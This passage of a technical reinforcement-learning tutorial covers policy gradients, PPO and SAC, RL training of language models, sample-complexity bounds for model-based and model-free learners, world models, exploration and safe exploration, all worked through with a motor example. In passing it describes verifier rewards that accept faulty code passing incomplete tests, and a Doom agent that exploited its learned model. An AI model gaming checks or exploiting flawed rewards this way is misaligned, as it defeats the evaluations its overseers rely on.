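A policy gradient is an average over the current policy's trajectories, so old trajectories become outdated as soon as θ changes. In principle, the agent can correct for this by weighting each old trajectory by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the agent again doesn't need to know p. But the ratio is a product over all steps, so if each action is 10% more likely under the new policy, a 100-step trajectory gets a weight of about 14,000.

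Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, uses the ratio of each single action's new probability to its old one, and limits how much the agent can gain by changing that ratio. With the common limit of 20%, if an action had probability 0.5 and a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.6 doesn't increase the objective further. If its advantage was negative, lowering its probability below 0.4 doesn't either. This limit lets the program take several gradient steps on one batch before discarding it.

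Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is off-policy and keeps its transitions in a replay buffer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, give its critic's target as

y = r + γ [ min(Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)) − β log π(a′|s′) ]

where the policy samples a′ and β is a positive weight. The two Q networks have slowly changing target copies, and taking the smaller estimate counteracts the upward bias of maximization. The last term is a bonus for unpredictable actions, which keeps the policy exploring. The actor learns to choose actions that score highly on the same sum, so SAC needs no separate search for the best torque.

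Sources disagree about how reliable PPO is. Kim and colleagues call it stable and easy to tune, while Gallici and colleagues call it "far from stable and simple" because it needs many implementation tricks and has no convergence proof with neural networks. Its popularity suggests it works well enough where fresh simulated data are easy to generate.

Off-policy methods reuse data but face the deadly triad. FlashSAC, a version of SAC, limits the size of the critic's weights, internal signals and gradients, and makes only two updates per 1,024 new transitions. Across more than 60 simulated tasks, it outperformed PPO, most clearly in tasks with many joints. *Mode-Dependent Rectification for Stable PPO Training* (2026) reports that similar normalization has had mixed results in on-policy methods, and investigates why one common form harms PPO.

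### Gradients through a simulator

A differentiable simulator provides another way to compute the policy gradient. It computes the next state as a smooth function of the current state and action, and it also provides that function's derivatives. Applying the chain rule then gives the effect of a small change in θ on the action, the next state, and every later reward.

Suppose a push of size a moves a cart from position 0 to position ka, and the reward is −(ka − 1)², so the best final position is 1. The derivative of the reward with respect to a is −2k(ka − 1). If k = 2 and a = 0.2, it equals 2.4, so the policy should push harder. This calculation is exact, but it requires k, which is part of the transition function. An engineer who wrongly believed k was −2 would get −5.6 and push less.

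Without knowing k, the agent has to try different pushes. A push of 0.3 earns −0.16 and a push of 0.1 earns −0.64. The rewards differ by 0.48 over a distance of 0.2, which again gives a slope of 2.4. The policy gradient works similarly, by varying actions at random and comparing rewards. It needs more trials, especially when a policy controls many joints at once, because the agent cannot tell from the reward which joint's variation helped.

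The policy gradient also works when the simulator has no useful derivative. The three-state motor jumps from Warm to Broken with no states in between, so its state cannot change by a small amount. The formula requires only that the policy's probabilities change smoothly with θ. An agent can also learn a differentiable model from data, but errors in that model then make the gradient inaccurate.

### Language models

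When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, the transitions are known, which they usually aren't, and the reward is the difficult part. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Appending the token gives the next state with probability 1. The training program can return to any earlier point in the text and continue differently, so it has a perfect generative model of the transitions.

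Dynamic programming is still infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 500 tokens. Policy gradients suit the problem well, since the model already outputs a probability for every token. Each transition has probability 1 and contributes log 1 = 0, so the log-probability of a reply, given the prompt, is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

The reward may depend on human judgement, in which case nobody can write down r. Chi and colleagues treat learning from human feedback as a separate setting, alongside simulators, live interaction and logs. Developers commonly collect comparisons between replies and train a second network to predict which one people prefer. They then train the policy to maximize the predicted preference, so the network's errors also affect what the policy learns. For mathematics or programming, a checker can compare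 the final answer with a known one or run the code against tests. Bista's *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers both preference rewards and these verifier-based objectives. A checker avoids some errors of judgement, but it can reward a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning, or faulty code that passes incomplete tests.

Because the program can restart from the same prompt, it can use the average reward of several answers as a baseline and doesn't need a critic. If it samples eight answers to one question and the checker accepts two, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

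The transitions become unknown again when the model acts through tools. After it sends a search query, runs a program or clicks a button on a website, the next state includes the result, and neither the model nor its trainers know the probabilities of the possible results in advance. The policy gradient still applies. The tool's output belongs to the terms in p, so the training program sums only over the tokens the model produced. Restarting is harder. A program can restore a text file to an earlier version, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

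## Estimating the model first, and how much data each approach needs

A learner that first estimates p and r can learn the same policy as Q-learning or a policy gradient method, but the two approaches may need very different amounts of data.

### The plug-in method

The simplest model-based learner counts outcomes. Its estimate of each transition probability is

p̂(s′|s,a) = (trials of a in s that led to s′) / (all trials of a in s)

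and its estimate of r(s,a) is the average reward from the same trials. It then treats both estimates as exact and runs value iteration or policy iteration on them. This is the plug-in method, which control engineers know as certainty equivalence.

Suppose ten trials of Fast in the Cool state turn the motor Warm three times, and the learner happens to estimate everything else correctly. Its equations are

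V(Cool) = 2 + 0.9 [ 0.7 V(Cool) + 0.3 V(Warm) ]

V(Warm) = 1 + 0.45 [ V(Cool) + V(Warm) ]

Solving the estimated model gives values of about 16.7 for Cool and 15.5 for Warm, compared with true values of 15.5 and 14.5. The value for Cool is too high because the model's probability of warming up is too low. But Slow has a value of only 16.0 in Cool, so the planner still picks Fast when Cool and Slow when Warm, which is optimal. For this motor, no error in the estimated probabilities of moving between Cool and Warm would change the policy.

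The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. With ten trials of each action, the estimate for Cool is typically off by about 1, and with a thousand, by about 0.1.

### How model errors become value errors

Chen and colleagues derive an exact formula for the error in the value of a fixed policy π when the rewards are known:

V̂^π − V^π = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P̂ − P) V^π

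Here P and P̂ are the true and estimated matrices of state-to-state probabilities under π. Multiplying (P̂ − P)V^π by γ gives the error in a single backup. The inverse matrix adds up these errors over all future steps, weighting each state's error by how often the estimated model visits that state. In the example, the backup for a Cool motor is wrong by 0.9 × 0.2 × (15.5 − 14.5) = 0.18. The estimated model makes 6.7 discounted visits to Cool, so the total error is 6.7 × 0.18 ≈ 1.2.

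The formula leads to a general bound. Let δ be the largest error in any reward, and let τ be the largest share of probability that the estimate puts on the wrong next states. Then

|V̂^π(s) − V^π(s)| ≤ [ δ + γτ × (highest value − lowest value) ] / (1−γ)

where the highest and lowest values are those of V^π. Theorists call results of this kind the simulation lemma, after work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. With rewards between 0 and 1, values can differ by up to 1/(1−γ), so a transition error of τ can shift a value by as much as γτ/(1−γ)². When γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 in the probabilities can shift a value by nearly 10, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. As with reward errors, the policy that looks best in the estimated model can lose at most twice the bound, if the bound holds for every policy.

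The effect of misplaced probability depends as much on where it goes as on how much there is. Suppose running a Cool motor Fast actually breaks it 2% of the time, and otherwise leaves it Cool or turns it Warm with equal probability. Fifty trials have a 36% chance of showing no breakage. A model that omits breakage misplaces only 0.02 of the probability, a tenth as much as in the earlier example, but it overstates the value of Cool by 1.4. The error is this large because a broken motor is worth 15 less than a working one, whereas Cool and Warm differ by only 1.

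The dependence on 1/(1−γ)² reflects losses that can occur, not just an artifact of the proof. In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study an agent that receives imperfect forecasts of its next several transitions. They find that a forecast error of ε causes a loss of at most order ε/(1−γ)², and that this bound does not grow in proportion to how far ahead the forecasts reach. They also construct cases where the loss is that large.

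### How much data the plug-in method needs

Based on the simulation lemma, one could sample until every row of p̂ is accurate, though this wastes samples. Estimating one row to within error τ takes about S/τ² samples, where S is the number of possible next states. Keeping the value error below ε requires τ of about ε(1−γ)², so estimating all SA rows takes on the order of S²A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples.

The plug-in method actually needs far less. With a generative model and rewards between 0 and 1, it finds a policy within ε of the best from about

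SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms.

One factor of S disappears because a backup needs only the average value of the next states, which is a single number. Suppose an action can lead to 10,000 states and the learner has sampled it 1,000 times. Most of the estimated probabilities are zero and few are close to correct, but the estimated average next value is typically within 2% of the range of values. Chen and colleagues conclude that a learner can estimate values with far less data than it needs to estimate p.

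A factor of 1/(1−γ) disappears because the noise can't be at its worst at every step. The return lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so its variance is at most on the order of 1/(1−γ)². That variance is the discounted sum of the variances at each step, as in the calculation with the motor's TD errors. Assuming the worst at each step separately would allow a total of 1/(1−γ)³.

No method can improve on this rate in general. For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it fails, with a failure probability of 1−γ per step. With γ = 0.9, raising the failure probability from 10% to 10.4% lowers the machine's value by 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a rise from 1% to 1.004% has the same effect. Estimating the failure probability that precisely takes about 5,400 trials in the first case and 6.2 million in the second, roughly the thousandfold increase given by the formula. A learner may have to do this separately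 for each of the SA state-action pairs.

The upper bound was hard to prove because the plug-in method uses the same samples to choose a policy and to evaluate it. A policy may look best only because the samples happened to favor it, and standard error bounds don't apply to values that depend on the samples. Chen and colleagues' proof handles one state at a time. It replaces the state with one that the agent can never leave and that gives a constant reward, chosen to keep the state's value the same. This leaves all other states' values unchanged too, but the modified model no longer uses the samples taken in that state, so the proof can treat them as fresh data.

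Early proofs applied only when the learner already had a lot of data. With γ = 0.99 and 10,000 states, where values can reach 100, a 2013 proof covers values of ε up to 0.1 and a 2020 proof covers values up to 10. Later proofs cover the whole range. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, removed the remaining logarithmic gaps. They show that

37² × ln(16SA/η) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples per pair are enough, where η is the permitted probability of failure. They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to a constant. The formula describes how the need for data grows, and is a poor guide to how much to collect. For three states, two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and η = 5%, it asks for about ten million samples of every action in every state.

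Their lower bound is for non-adaptive sampling, in which the learner fixes the number of samples per pair in advance. Chi and colleagues quote a 2013 bound of the same form for all algorithms, but Zurek and Chen report gaps in its proof. The best bound they cite for adaptive sampling has ln(1/η) in place of ln(SA/η). With 100,000 pairs and η = 5%, the two logarithms differ by a factor of about five, so an adaptive learner might need only about a fifth as many samples.

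Zurek and Chen also treat agents scored by their average reward per step, without discounting. The number of samples needed is then on the order of SAD/ε², where D, the diameter, is the expected time to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. For the motor, D is infinite because nothing leads back from Broken, so this bound gives no guarantee.

### Why plain Q-learning needs more

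Q-learning with a generative model updates every entry of its table once per round, using one new sample for each. Chen and colleagues prove that it gets within ε of Q* after a total of about

SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

samples, again leaving out constants and logarithms. This is 1/(1−γ) times as many as the plug-in method needs, or about 100 times as many when γ = 0.99.

A better proof could not remove the gap, because Gen Li and colleagues constructed a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning's mean squared error after T rounds is at least on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴T), up to logarithmic factors. The result assumes that the estimates start at zero and that the step sizes are either constant or shrink like 1/(1 + c(1−γ)t). This is a worst-case bound, and Q-learning may do much better on other problems.

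The extra factor comes from the upward bias of the maximum, as a rough calculation shows. Q-learning corrects its starting values slowly, so after T rounds the step size must still be at least about 1/((1−γ)T). With such steps, each estimate depends mainly on the latest (1−γ)T samples, which is the last 10,000 when γ = 0.99 and T is a million. In the hard problem, next-state values have a variance of about 1/(1−γ), so the noise left in each estimate is about 1/((1−γ)√T). Taking the maximum over two equally good actions turns this noise into an upward bias of similar size. The bias builds up over 1/(1−γ) steps to about 1/((1−γ)²√T), which falls to ε only when T reaches about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²).

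The plug-in method also takes a maximum over noisy estimates, but it averages all T samples with equal weight. This makes its noise, and therefore its bias, smaller by a factor of √(1−γ), which explains the difference in how many samples the methods need. TD learning avoids this bias because it takes no maximum, so errors from different rounds are as often negative as positive and largely cancel.

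Variance-reduced Q-learning, which Martin Wainwright analyzed in 2019, closes the gap for small ε. At the start of each stage, the learner freezes a copy of its table, Q̄, and uses a large batch of samples to estimate the full backup of Q̄ accurately. For each later update in the stage, it draws a new sample, computes the target under both Q and Q̄, and adds the difference to the backup estimated from the batch.

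Suppose the frozen values for the motor are 15 for Cool and 14.2 for Warm, and the current values are 15.3 and 14.4. The ordinary target for Fast in the Cool state is 15.77 if the motor stays Cool and 14.96 if it turns Warm. The full backup of the frozen values is 15.14, so the corrected target is 15.14 + 0.9 × (15.3 − 15) = 15.41 if the motor stays Cool and 15.14 + 0.9 × (14.4 − 14.2) = 15.32 if it turns Warm. The ordinary and corrected targets both average 15.365, but the corrected targets differ by only 0.09, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary ones.

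| Method | Samples needed | Accuracy covered | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | any ε | up to S²A |
| Q-learning | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | any ε | SA |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | ε up to 1 | a few times SA |

When values run up to 100, an error of 1 is very small, and an error of 10 might be acceptable if data is scarce. Chen and colleagues report that no known model-free algorithm reaches the optimal rate when ε is much larger than 1. The plug-in method does, and it can start to beat guessing with about 1/(1−γ) samples per state-action pair. They suspect that model-free methods are inherently worse in this range, but nobody has proved it. It is also not known whether any method can reach the optimal rate for every ε with a small memory.

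### A comparison with continuous states

In linear-quadratic control, the state is a list of continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. The next state is a linear function of the state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. The optimal policy is also linear, and engineers can compute it exactly if they know the dynamics, so the problem is a convenient test case.

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compares the two approaches when both have a lot of data. To evaluate a policy, least-squares TD, a version of batch TD(0) for linear combinations of features, can need more samples than the plug-in method by a factor at least as large as the number of state variables. To find a policy in a simple family of problems, policy gradients needed more samples than the model-based method by several factors of the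 number of state variables and controls, and common baselines did not remove this gap.

Counting equations helps explain why estimating the model can take less data. Suppose a robot with 12 state variables follows a fixed linear policy without noise. Its value function is quadratic with 78 coefficients, and TD learning gets one equation from each transition, so it needs 78 transitions. The matrix that describes the robot's motion has 144 coefficients, but each transition supplies 12 equations, one per variable, so 12 transitions are enough. The next state contains much more information than the cost, but TD learning reduces it to a single number.

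This comparison favors the plug-in method because the true dynamics are linear. If an engineer fits a linear model to a robot whose joints stick or slip, more data reduces the noise in the coefficients but can't correct the form of the model. A model-free method that makes no assumption about the dynamics could then find a better policy.

### Dyna and learned world models

A learner can also combine the two approaches. In Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, the agent makes a Q-learning update after each real step and records the transition in a model. It then makes further updates with transitions drawn from the model, for states and actions the agent has already tried.

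This can save a lot of real experience. In the earlier example, breaking one motor moved Q(Warm, Fast) from 0 to −5. Nine more updates on the recorded outcome brought it to −9.99, whereas plain Q-learning would have to break nine more motors to get there. In a maze experiment in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent took about 25 episodes to find a good route without model updates, about five with five model updates per real step, and three with 50.

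When the model is a table of past transitions, Dyna works much like experience replay in DQN. The two differ when the model can generalize, because the model can then generate transitions that the agent has never observed.

A world model is a neural network that does this for images and other complex observations. Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed Dreamer, the best-known line of agents that use one. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and another network predicts how that list changes after each action. Other outputs predict the reward and whether the episode ends. An actor and a critic then train on simulated runs of about 15 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond that. The agent uses the improved policy to collect new data, retrains the model, and repeats the process.

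DreamerV3, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples, a task that requires a long series of intermediate steps before the main reward. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), learned its model from recordings of human play and practiced only inside that model. It then collected diamonds in the real game, though only rarely.

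Other world models are used for planning, without a learned policy. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of internet video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. To pick up or move an object, the robot searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted result resembles an image of the goal, carries out the first action, and searches again.

A model also doesn't have to predict everything, because by the simulation lemma an error matters only if it changes the reward or the average value of the next state. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) applied this idea to Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its model learned to predict rewards, values and good moves without having to reproduce the board or the screen.

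### How a planner exploits model errors

Planning searches for the actions with the best predicted results, so it tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. This is the same maximization bias, but over whole plans.

Suppose the motor has twenty extra settings. Each gives a reward of 3 when the motor is Cool, but has a 20% chance of breaking it at each step. If the motor doesn't break, it stays Cool. The learner tries each setting ten times. Each setting has an 11% chance of never breaking a motor in ten trials, so the chance that at least one of the twenty looks safe is about 90%. The planner then picks a setting that looks safe and predicts a value of 3/(1−0.9) = 30. The real value is about 10.7, less than the 15.5 available from Fast and Slow. A hundred trials of each setting would almost certainly show that all twenty are unsafe, but would break around 400 motors.

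With a world model, the number of possible plans is practically unlimited, and many lead to situations that the training data don't cover. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a Doom level in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. It scored about 2,090 in the least random version of the model but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than an agent that acted at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, these tricks stopped working reliably. The agent's score fell to about 920 in the model but rose to about 1,090 in the real game.

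Errors also compound over long plans. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong, a 15-step run has a 14% chance of containing such an error and a 100-step run has a 63% chance. Janner and colleagues therefore started many short imagined runs from states the agent had really visited (*When to Trust Your Model*, 2019). Dreamer's limit of about 15 steps has a similar effect. However, shorter runs rely more on the critic, whose estimates may also be wrong.

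Some planners train several models on the same data and rely less on plans for which the models' predictions differ. This works best where data are scarce, since the models then tend to generalize differently. It doesn't help if all the models make the same mistake, such as leaving out a type of failure that never occurred in the data.

As with Q-learning, live interaction corrects some overestimates, because the agent tries the action and observes the poor result. The bad outcome has to happen at least once, which may be harmless in Doom but not with a motor. Interaction doesn't correct underestimates in the same way, because the planner avoids the actions that the model underrates.

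### Memory, computation and reuse

The strongest argument for estimating a model is that it requires less data. Suppose a machine has three states and two actions, γ = 0.99, each trial takes a second, and an error of 10 in the values is acceptable. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give 60,000 samples for the plug-in method, or about 17 hours, and 6 million for Q-learning, or about 69 days. If a simulator produces a million samples per second, the difference is a few seconds and hardly matters.

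The estimated model often takes less memory than a full table of S²A entries, because with n samples per state-action pair, each row of p̂ has at most n nonzero entries. In the earlier example with 10,000 states and 10 actions, 100 samples per pair give at most 10 million nonzero entries, a hundredth of the full table.

The computation in this example is also manageable. Zurek and Chen show that the planner doesn't have to solve the estimated model exactly, since any policy within 1/((1−γ)n) of the best in that model has the same guarantee. At γ = 0.99, value iteration takes on the order of a thousand sweeps to get that close. With 10 million entries, this is about 10 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a minute. The learner needs more computation if it replans after every few samples, as many methods for live interaction do. With neural networks, training the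 world model and generating imagined runs can take far more computation than a model-free update.

A model can also serve more than one task. Suppose the motor's owner starts to pay for cooling, so that running a Warm motor Slow costs 1 instead of earning 1. A planner with the correct p can recompute the values without new trials and find that a Cool motor should now run Slow, which is worth 10, compared with 9.4 for Fast. A table of Q values isn't enough to work this out, because each value combines the old rewards with the transition probabilities. A model-free learner that has kept its past transitions can replace their rewards and train again, but storing those transitions removes its memory advantage.

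Partial knowledge of p helps too. In the setting Lu and colleagues study, forecasts cover some of the actions, and the learner estimates transition probabilities only for the rest. If forecasts cover seven of ten actions, the learner needs 70% fewer transition samples. It also needs past forecasts to learn what future ones are likely to contain, but it needs fewer of them when each forecast reaches further ahead.

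## Why unknown actions must be tried, and when trying them does lasting harm

An agent that knows p and r can reject an action without trying it. A learner in live interaction doesn't know them, so it must spend some of its time on exploration, trying actions that look inferior or that it knows nothing about. Exploration competes with exploitation, which means taking the action that currently looks best. Exploring badly wastes time, and on a machine that can break, any exploration may cause damage that later learning can't repair.

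### Why random trial can be hopeless

The simplest way to explore is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-rated action otherwise. The cliff-walking agents followed this rule with ε = 0.1. It is enough for the motor, where a single random action reveals something new, but it works badly when the agent must take many correct actions in a row before it gets any reward.

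Consider a chain of 20 states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and from the last state it reaches a goal. The wrong action sends the agent back to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it tosses a coin at every step. Let E_n be the average number of steps it takes to make n right moves in a row. After n − 1 right moves the agent makes one more, and half the time it has to begin again:

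E_n = E_{n−1} + 1 + ½ E_n, so E_n = 2E_{n−1} + 2

Starting from E_0 = 0, this gives E_1 = 2, E_2 = 6, E_3 = 14 and, in general, E_n = 2^(n+1) − 2. For 20 right moves, the average is 2,097,150 steps. Each extra state roughly doubles the average, so a chain of 30 states takes about 2.1 billion steps.

An ε-greedy agent that breaks ties at random does no better, because all its estimates stay at zero until it first reaches the goal. It can do far worse if the wrong action gives a small immediate reward and the agent has come to prefer that action in every state. With ε = 0.1, it then makes the right move only 5% of the time and takes about 10²⁶ steps on average to reach the goal.

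An agent that remembers what it has tried needs at most 230 steps. In the worst case it picks the wrong action first in every state. Its failed attempts then take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps, and the final run takes 20.

### Optimism

Remembering one outcome per action is not enough when outcomes are random, because a good action can look bad through bad luck. Many algorithms therefore rate each action near the top of the range that the data still allow, and then take the highest-rated one. Chen and colleagues trace this principle, called optimism, to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins on problems with a single state, such as choosing among slot machines. If the noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1, a suitable score for an action is

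average reward + √( 2 ln(T²/δ) / n )

where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action, T is the total number of rounds, and δ is a small permitted probability of error. The second term is the exploration bonus.

For example, let T = 10,000 and δ = 0.1. An action with an average of 0.6 over 1,000 trials scores 0.80, while one with an average of 0.5 over ten trials scores 2.54. The agent picks the second action and, if its average stays at 0.5, keeps picking it until it has tried it about 450 times. If the high score was justified, the agent earns a high reward, and if not, the new data lower the score. Distinguishing two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials. Each trial of the worse action loses Δ in average reward, so the total loss is on the order of 1/Δ.

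UCB-VI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration, applies the same idea to problems with many states. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode it estimates p by counting, as in the plug-in method, and then works backwards from the last step:

Q(s,a) ← min{ r(s,a) + Σ_s′ p̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) + b(s,a), H }

The bonus b(s,a) is roughly H/√n, or smaller if the values of the possible next states differ little. Untried actions keep the maximum value, H. The backups carry these high values to earlier states, so the agent plans a route to whatever it has not yet tried. On the chain, an untried action in the fifteenth state raises the value of the moves to the right that lead there. An agent that chooses by coin toss makes those 14 moves in a row once in 16,384 attempts on average.

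Q-learning can also use bonuses. In the version by Jin and colleagues, every entry starts at H, and each target includes a bonus proportional to √(H³/n). The step size for the nth trial of an action is (H+1)/(H+n). With H = 20, the hundredth trial gets a weight of 0.175, compared with 0.01 under steps of 1/n, so early errors fade much faster. These step sizes also limit how much an error's weight grows when it passes from one step's values to the estimates for the step before. Each pass multiplies the weight by at most 1 + 1/H, so over H steps it grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7.

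### Regret, and the best possible rates

The usual measure of how well an agent explores is its regret. Belomestny and colleagues describe this as the loss from using a learning policy instead of an optimal one from the outset. Over K episodes, where the agent follows policy π_k in episode k from starting state s_k, the regret is

Regret(K) = Σ_k [ V*(s_k) − V^{π_k}(s_k) ]

The regret of an agent that stops improving grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. If regret grows like √K instead, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

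The following bounds from Chen and colleagues omit constants and logarithmic factors and apply when the transition probabilities can differ from one step of an episode to the next.

| Algorithm | Regret after K episodes | When the bound holds |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI | √(SAH³K) | K above about S³AH³ |
| MVP, a variant of UCB-VI | √(SAH³K) | any K |
| Q-learning, simple bonus | √(SAH⁵K) | any K |
| Q-learning, variance-based bonus | √(SAH⁴K) | large K |
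| Lower bound for every algorithm | √(SAH³K) | K above about SAH |

With 20 states, two actions and 20 steps per episode, the condition for UCB-VI is about 128 million episodes. Nobody knows whether UCB-VI needs that many or whether a better proof would remove the condition. MVP avoids the condition by updating its estimate for an action only when the number of trials has doubled, which makes the estimates easier to analyze. In the same example, MVP's bound on average loss per episode falls to 1, out of a possible 20, after about 320,000 episodes. The bound for Q-learning with a simple bonus takes 400 times as many episodes to fall that far. More elaborate versions of Q-learning match the lower bound only after a long initial period.

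MVP needs about SAH⁴/ε² sampled transitions to find a policy within ε of the best. A learner with a generative model needs as many in the worst case, even though it can query any state directly. In this setting, having to reach states by acting therefore adds almost nothing to the worst-case number of transitions. Discounted problems still lack comparable results that hold without an initial period.

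### What the guarantees assume

All of these bounds rely on restarts. The proof of the lower bound uses problems with a state that gives no reward and that the agent can't leave until the episode ends. In each step, ordinary actions lead there with probability 1/H, and the best action is only slightly safer. In 20-step episodes, an agent that takes ordinary actions ends up in this state more than 60% of the time. The agent has to enter it many times to learn which action is safer, and it can do so only because each new episode gives it a fresh start.

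For the motor, this means a free replacement after every breakage. A planner that knows p never runs a Warm motor Fast, but a learner without prior knowledge can discover the danger only by breaking one.

Optimism makes the learner seek out this danger. Suppose it already knows that Slow is worth 14.5 when Warm, and that every possible total lies between −10 and 20. With 95% confidence, the true average of such totals is at most 36.7/√n above the average of n trials. If the first trial of Fast breaks the motor, for a total of −10, the upper limit for Fast is −10 + 36.7 = 26.7, capped at 20, so the learner tries Fast again. After a second breakage the limit is about 16, which is still above 14.5. After a third it falls to about 11, and the learner stops trying Fast. The proofs require bonuses larger than 36.7/√n, so a learner that used them would break more motors before stopping.

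Many theorists who study a single run without restarts still rule out lasting harm by assuming that some policy leads from every state to every other, a property often called ergodicity. The motor lacks this property because it can never leave the Broken state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that trial-and-error algorithms in general work only if catastrophe is impossible.

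Without some such assumption, no learner can guarantee good results. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell beforehand which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step. Whatever strategy the learner uses, it has at least a 50% chance of ending up in Hell under one of the two possible assignments of actions to outcomes. Under that assignment, its expected regret over T steps is at least about T/2, and further experience can't reduce it.

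### Agents that try everything

One response is to compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so that past mistakes no longer count. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this lenient standard causes problems.

In this setting, an agent acts forever without restarts and receives rewards between 0 and 1. The environment can follow any rule whose probabilities a computer can calculate, including one that depends on the whole history. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. An agent with a broken motor can still meet this standard, because its value is compared with the best achievable with that broken motor.

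The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum. Under this assumption, any event happens with probability 1 or eventually becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in Cohen and colleagues' term, "incapacitated".

The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries one of them only ten times in such a situation. Another possible environment behaves identically until an eleventh trial, after which it gives maximal rewards forever. The agent never makes that trial, so its experience is the same in both environments. One more trial would reach the maximum value in the second environment, but the agent's value falls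 short of it by a fixed amount infinitely often, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

Suppose one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least q each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving n trials is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. With q = 1/1,000, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 trials and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The agent can avoid this only if the opportunity stops recurring. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose gap vanishes only on average over time.

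The convergence theorem for Q-learning also requires infinitely many trials of every action, but as a condition on the data. Here the goal itself requires them, whatever algorithm the agent uses. Cohen and colleagues also criticize the habit of assuming ergodicity. They argue that an algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only slightly worse with another, whereas one designed on the assumption that every mistake is reversible can fail completely when a mistake isn't.

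The theorem is less alarming in some respects than its title. It sets no time limit on destruction, which could happen long after the agent's useful life. "Incapacitated" also covers harmless cases, such as when an engineer fits a device that prevents a Warm motor from running Fast. Destruction is then inaccessible, but the motor still works as intended. The theorem also requires the agent to do well in every computable environment, including absurd ones in which a harmful action suddenly becomes rewarding after a million trials. A designer who can rule out such environments beforehand avoids the conclusion, but this requires some prior knowledge of p.

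### Settling for less than optimality

An agent can also give up the guarantee of eventually finding the best policy. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, accepting a small chance that he could fly and would never find out.

A Bayesian agent, which weighs possible environments by their probability, can make the same choice. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability ½ to the reward never changing to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, trying the uncertain action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a trial at step 100 gives 0, the probability that the action will never give 1 rises to at least 102/103. Another trial then has a value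 of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring and would not discover a reward that began at step 200.

Suppose the motor's agent knows everything except whether running Fast is dangerous when Warm. If it is safe, running Fast forever is worth 20, and if it isn't, one trial is worth −10. The alternative is worth 14.5. If the agent believes the probability of danger is q, the expected value of a trial is 20 − 30q, so the agent tries it only if q is below about 18%. If the penalty for a breakage is 1,000 instead of 10, the limit drops to about 0.5%. The decision is reasonable given the agent's beliefs, but an agent that wrongly starts with q = 0.1% would still break the first motor.

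### Exploring only where return is possible

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety in terms of the agent's ability to return to its home state. Suppose the experiment is ended at an unpredictable time. A policy is safe at level 0.98 if a return policy would then bring the agent home from its current state with probability at least 0.98, taking into account the agent's uncertainty about p.

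If home is the Cool state, running a Cool motor Fast is safe because a Warm motor can cool down again. Whether the agent may run a Warm motor Fast depends on its beliefs. If it believes the motor has a 10% chance of breaking, it may try this once at a safety level of 0.9 but not at 0.98.

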